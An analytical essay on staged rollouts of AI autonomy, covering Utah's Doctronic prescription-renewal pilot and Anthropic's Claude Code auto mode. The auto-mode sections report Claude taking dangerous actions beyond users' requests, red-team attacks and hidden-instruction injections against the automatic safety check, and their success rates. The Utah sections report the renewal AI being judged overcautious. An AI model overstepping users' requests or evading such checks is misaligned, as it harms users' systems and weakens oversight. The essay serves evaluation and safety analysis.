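Doctronic's main evidence was a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that these results impressed the Department of Commerce and convinced the founders that the system could safely renew prescriptions.

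But urgent care is a different task. A clinician there diagnoses someone who has just fallen ill, while a clinician renewing a prescription already has a diagnosis on file and decides whether a drug that suited the patient last year still does. The answer may depend on kidney function, blood pressure or a hospital stay since then. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written four months after the launch, makes much the same distinction. It notes that a patient's history over time matters most in long-term illness, and that neither one look at pharmacy records nor one conversation with an AI reliably captures that history.

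The 99.2% is therefore reasonable evidence that the system can follow a medical conversation, but weak evidence about renewals. Doctronic could have tested renewals more directly by replaying old requests, including some where a later blood test showed that the renewal had been a mistake. The state did have clinical experts review the drug list before launch, and it removed several drugs they considered too risky.

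### 250 patients in total

News reports differ on how many renewals physicians would check in advance. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication before the AI handled that class on its own. The first phase of the signed agreement covers "the first 250 patients processed through the system", whatever drugs they take, and the agreement has no separate rule for each class. The drug list has nine classes, so the reported version would have required 2,250 checks.

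| Phase | Patients | When a physician checks | Highest harm rate that a clean record would leave open, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before the renewal reaches the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Afterwards, for every renewal | 0.24%, counting phase one |
| Three | Everyone after that | Afterwards, for 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on volume and on what the sample misses |

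These phases match the retailer's top three tiers, and Utah doesn't skip the tier where someone reviews every decision afterwards. The last column is calculated with the zero-failure rule. The 0.24% bound is slightly too low, because it counts 250 patients whose renewals a physician could still stop. The 1,000 patients in phase two alone would support a bound of only 0.3%.

Fortune (2026) reported that the founders think tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. If 20,000 did, a harm rate of 0.24% would mean 48 people harmed. A system that harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 29% chance of getting through all 1,250 without harming anyone.

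There is even less evidence for the most dangerous drugs. Five of the 192 entries on the original list are anti-clotting drugs, which can cause serious bleeding. If patients were spread evenly across the list, about 33 of the first 1,250 would take one of these drugs, and 33 cases without harm could not rule out a harm rate of 9%. The per-class version would have partly solved this problem.

Phase two could also end too early. If 20,000 patients a year used the system, it would reach 1,000 patients in 18 days, before any of them had finished a 30-day supply. Some harm from a wrong renewal takes weeks to appear, but the agreement doesn't require Doctronic to wait for it.

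The agreement also sets no pass marks. In phase one, Doctronic must measure how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The document doesn't specify what rate of physician agreement would open phase two or what rate would close the pilot. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but there is no stopping rule, so nobody can tell in advance what result would lead it to do so.

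In phase three, reviewers would be slow to detect rare errors. At 20,000 renewals a year, they would read between 83 and 167 a month. An error that occurs in one of every 1,000 renewals would appear in their sample about once every six to twelve months.

### The first five months

The first patients had at least volunteered. Doctronic has to tell them that they are dealing with an AI and how to complain to the state, and they can ask for a physician at any point. However, volunteers may not resemble other patients, and state officials acknowledged in their May memo that they didn't know how users had selected themselves.

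In May, the state published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. Physicians judged that the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on.

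A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. This figure is biased in the AI's favor, because a second review of only the disputed cases could raise it but not lower it. Second physicians would probably have objected to some of the undisputed renewals if they had reviewed those too.

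Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. If it were 250 cases, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, including about five that neither physician supported. The true share of recommended renewals without either physician's support could then be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Not all of those renewals would be harmful errors, since a missing laboratory result often turns out to be normal.

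Physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, the physician could make the same mistake. Any approval record has this weakness, and here the reviewers also worked for Doctronic. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun. Those evaluators would learn more if they could see each patient's full medical record.

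About three months after launch, officials reported in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that they knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. But a physician had approved every renewal, so this record reflects the combined performance of the AI and the physician. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, argues that agreement with reviewers shows that the system follows a protocol, not that its renewals avoid harm over time.

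The state also had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it plans to measure most of them in later phases. Its memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could help only patients who stop taking their medicines because renewing is difficult, and nobody has shown how many of them this system would reach.

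### The licensing board asks for a suspension

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately. Its members, most of them physicians, wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that renewals aren't clerical work, because a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions each time, and that patients who renew without this assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years.

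State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the programme already met the ordinary standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that phase two would start only after phase one had shown consistent safety. The officials offered to review the data with the board, which has only an advisory role.

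The officials were right that phase one adds little risk if its physicians review the cases carefully. But that doesn't settle the board's objection to phase three, when nobody would reassess most patients before they received the drug. The American College of Physicians later urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed they were safe. Nobody can fully meet that condition in advance, but it would be sensible to require independent reviewers to check the phase one cases against full medical records before phase two starts.

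In a May memo addressing the substance of the dispute, state officials explained that they had considered requiring access to each patient's electronic health record and decided against it. They argued that ordinary renewals often go through with little information, since a covering clinician may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already issue an emergency refill of some drugs without the prescriber. A strict requirement would also shut out many patients without a regular doctor, a group that by one estimate makes up 22% of Utah adults.

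The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, but officials conceded that it isn't a complete defence, because a pharmacist or emergency doctor can see and question the patient. As a compromise, they recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and that it log why patients decline.

They also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and similar drugs from the list. Patients on some blood thinners would need current laboratory results on file and would first have to answer questions about bleeding. Any positive answer would send the case to a physician. The same memo had described the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the first screening had evidently not settled which drugs those were. It's good that the state tightened the rules while physicians were still approving every renewal,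 because a faster pilot might have found these gaps only after patients were harmed.

### Liability and a widening scope

The agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue Doctronic, but it doesn't require the company to carry insurance. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, and Becker's Hospital Review described the policy as holding the system to the same standard as a physician. But officials found a statement in the company's terms of service that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At the reported price of $4 per renewal, the limit would nearly always have been $200.

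These terms could have undermined the policy, because liability insurance generally pays only what the insured company legally owes. A court might have refused to enforce them, but the patient would have had to go to court to find out. The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. Its slides for the board later listed updated liability terms and the removal of one drug among the improvements.

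The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Courts haven't decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, according to Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law and member of Utah's advisory group on healthcare AI, who spoke to Marketplace for *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Under the agreement, Utah also won't discipline a Doctronic provider just for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, so a patient could have a prescription with a doctor's name on it that no doctor had read.

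In a commentary that TechTarget describes, Mello also warned of "scope creep". Once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it received at the start. Doctronic's founders have already told Fierce Healthcare that they hoped to add injectable drugs once the system had proved safe, and told Fortune that they hoped to move on to new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, in low-risk cases.

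Adjusting the current system is a smaller change that may matter sooner. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found some of its referrals overcautious. A tuned system would approve renewals for patients whom the old one sent to a physician, and the old record provides the least evidence about those patients. The agreement lets the office's director amend the plan in writing, but it doesn't require the count of 250 or 1,000 patients to restart when the system changes. The state could add that requirement. Its officials said they weren't rushing to reduce the overcaution.

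### The pilot in autumn 2026

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Fierce Healthcare reported that the state and the licensing board had set up a joint working group. Fierce Healthcare also described phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case.

In October, Yesil still described reducing human oversight as a plan that depended on the safety results. Other companies in the state's programme were moving into renewals for chronic disease and first prescriptions for acne. The state had also asked the licensing board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Writing a first prescription is harder than renewing one, so Doctronic's record on renewals shouldn't count for much there.

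Doctronic's agreement runs for twelve months from 24 October 2025, and the state can extend it once, by up to a year. Unless officials have kept phase one open beyond 250 patients, the system has handled fewer than 36 a month. Another 1,000 patients at that pace would take more than two years, so the pilot would expire before phase two was complete, even with the full extension. Officials will have to find more patients, accept a weaker claim or change the agreement, and they should decide which before they see the next results.

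### How auto mode reached its users

Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command that could do damage. In auto mode, software checks such actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and everything else runs without the user's approval. A user who previously read each request is making the same jump that the retailer's managers want to make.

| Stage | Who used auto mode | Who decided |
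|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic |
| From March 2026 | Users who switched it on | Each user |
| From 14 August 2026 | New sessions on individual and team plans | Anthropic, unless the user had fixed another setting |
| Later | Enterprise and cloud customers | Anthropic, though administrators can turn it off |

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", and that it matched or beat manual review on every measure. This claim is more specific than anything said at Utah's launch because it names a baseline. But it sets no maximum acceptable rate of harm, and an inattentive average user is easy to outperform.

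The order of release makes sense for limiting damage. Anthropic's staff went first, and large companies, where one bad command can affect the most people, go last and have time to review the change. But the August switch wasn't much like a canary deployment, because Anthropic didn't announce a trial on a small share of users, and the new default reached users who had never chosen a setting.

### Autonomy that users had already granted

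Anthropic's best argument for automatic approval is that many users had already stopped supervising. They approved 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Users rejected more when they expected to find something worth changing. They rejected 39% of Claude's plans, but only 3% of its individual requests.

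Anthropic's autonomy study had already found in February that full automatic approval is more common among experienced users. Selection could explain part of the difference, since people who feel they must check every action may give up on the agent early. Still, experienced users who approve everything are in effect certifying the agent themselves. If one of them had run 750 sessions in a row without a mishap, the zero-failure rule would support a claim of at most one mishap in 250 sessions. A user who runs ten sessions a day could still have one every 25 days. The claim also holds only if the user would have noticed every mishap, which is hard without checking the agent's actions.

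A default that checks these users' commands is probably an improvement for them. The effect is less clear for people who still carefully review each request before approving it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them.

### Fifty-two real cases and 1,053 testers

For the earlier evidence, Anthropic collected 52 real cases from its own staff in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond the employee's request. Auto mode let about nine of them (17%) through. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

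Before changing the default, Anthropic ran a much larger experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

| Outcome for the dangerous command | Number of 1,053 |
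|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode blocked it | 137 |
| Only auto mode blocked it | 800 |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 |
| Neither blocked it | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The gap between the testers and auto mode is far too large to be chance, and it is the strongest evidence for the new default.

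The experiment may still overstate the difference in ordinary work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command threatened nothing of theirs. A developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the 52 real cases look more like reasonable problem-solving taken too far. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands there were. If all the testers saw variations on the same 20, the experiment measured people's attention 1,053 times but tested auto mode on only about 20 problems.

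The amount of harm also depends on how many risky actions the agent takes. The testers missed 910 commands and auto mode missed 116, about an eighth as many. If people respond by letting the agent take eight times as many risky actions, about as many dangerous ones will get through as before. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets Claude work unattended for longer, so monitoring should cover the number of actions per user as well as the share that go wrong.

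If the retailer's reviewers noticed only 13.6% of harmful errors, it would need about 220,000 apparently clean decisions to support its limit, instead of 30,000. Its reviewers make a different kind of decision, so the retailer would have to measure their catch rate with planted errors.

### What the flagged sessions can support

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live company database, counted as unintended if the user hadn't explicitly requested the action. Unintended serious harm appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

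These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have the higher rate of serious cases, at 7.2 per 10,000 sessions compared with 6.3 for manual sessions. If the systems flagged both at the same rate, auto mode's advantage would stand. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the two flagging rates.

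In May and June, users also chose their own mode, and those who switched on auto mode may have been more experienced or had better backups. They may also have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual sessions look worse. From August, the default also applied to people who had never thought about the choice, and a comparison among volunteers may not apply to them.

Grading by a model is a smaller problem, because the model would have to grade auto mode sessions more leniently than the others to create the gap. That could happen if its input showed which mode each session had used. Anthropic could have independent engineers regrade a few hundred sessions from each group with the mode hidden, and publish how often their grades matched the model's.

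### The vendor's interest

Anthropic gains when customers use its agent for longer, and it chose which results to publish. But it did have an outside AI safety company, Apollo Research, attack the automatic check with invented cases and then test the improved version, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't predict the rate in real use.

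A second company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off, so the test mostly shows that the models themselves resist these attacks and provides little evidence about what auto mode adds. The 720 attempts consisted of ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the zero-failure rule would exclude only success rates above about 4%.

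A randomised rollout would have given better evidence than any of these studies. In August, Anthropic could have made auto mode the default for a random half of the accounts without a fixed setting, left the other half on manual approval and compared serious harm across all sessions in both groups. Users could still have switched modes, as long as Anthropic counted each account in its original group. If serious harm occurs in one manual session in 10,000 and one auto mode session in 20,000, Anthropic would need about 470,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Examining that many sessions would be a lot of work, but a vendor with a popular product can collect them far more easily than one retailer can.

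### Gates within a session and gates for the rollout

Auto mode has a clear stopping rule within a session. If the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users can also return to manual approval at any time, so rollback is quick and needs no extra staff, although it can't restore a deleted database.

Anthropic has published no comparable rule for the rollout. Its announcement doesn't give a rate of serious harm that would have delayed the August change or would reverse it now. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but nothing enforces this, and a user who never reads the recommendation gets automatic approval by default. A company with such systems should have its administrator require manual approval for them.

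On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The company says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the data in the announcement are only for Claude Code. A coding agent's mistakes often leave a record that a developer can use to undo them, whereas an email sent to the wrong person can't be retrieved. An agent that sends email therefore needs its own measurements, much as prescription renewals needed more than a study of urgent care.
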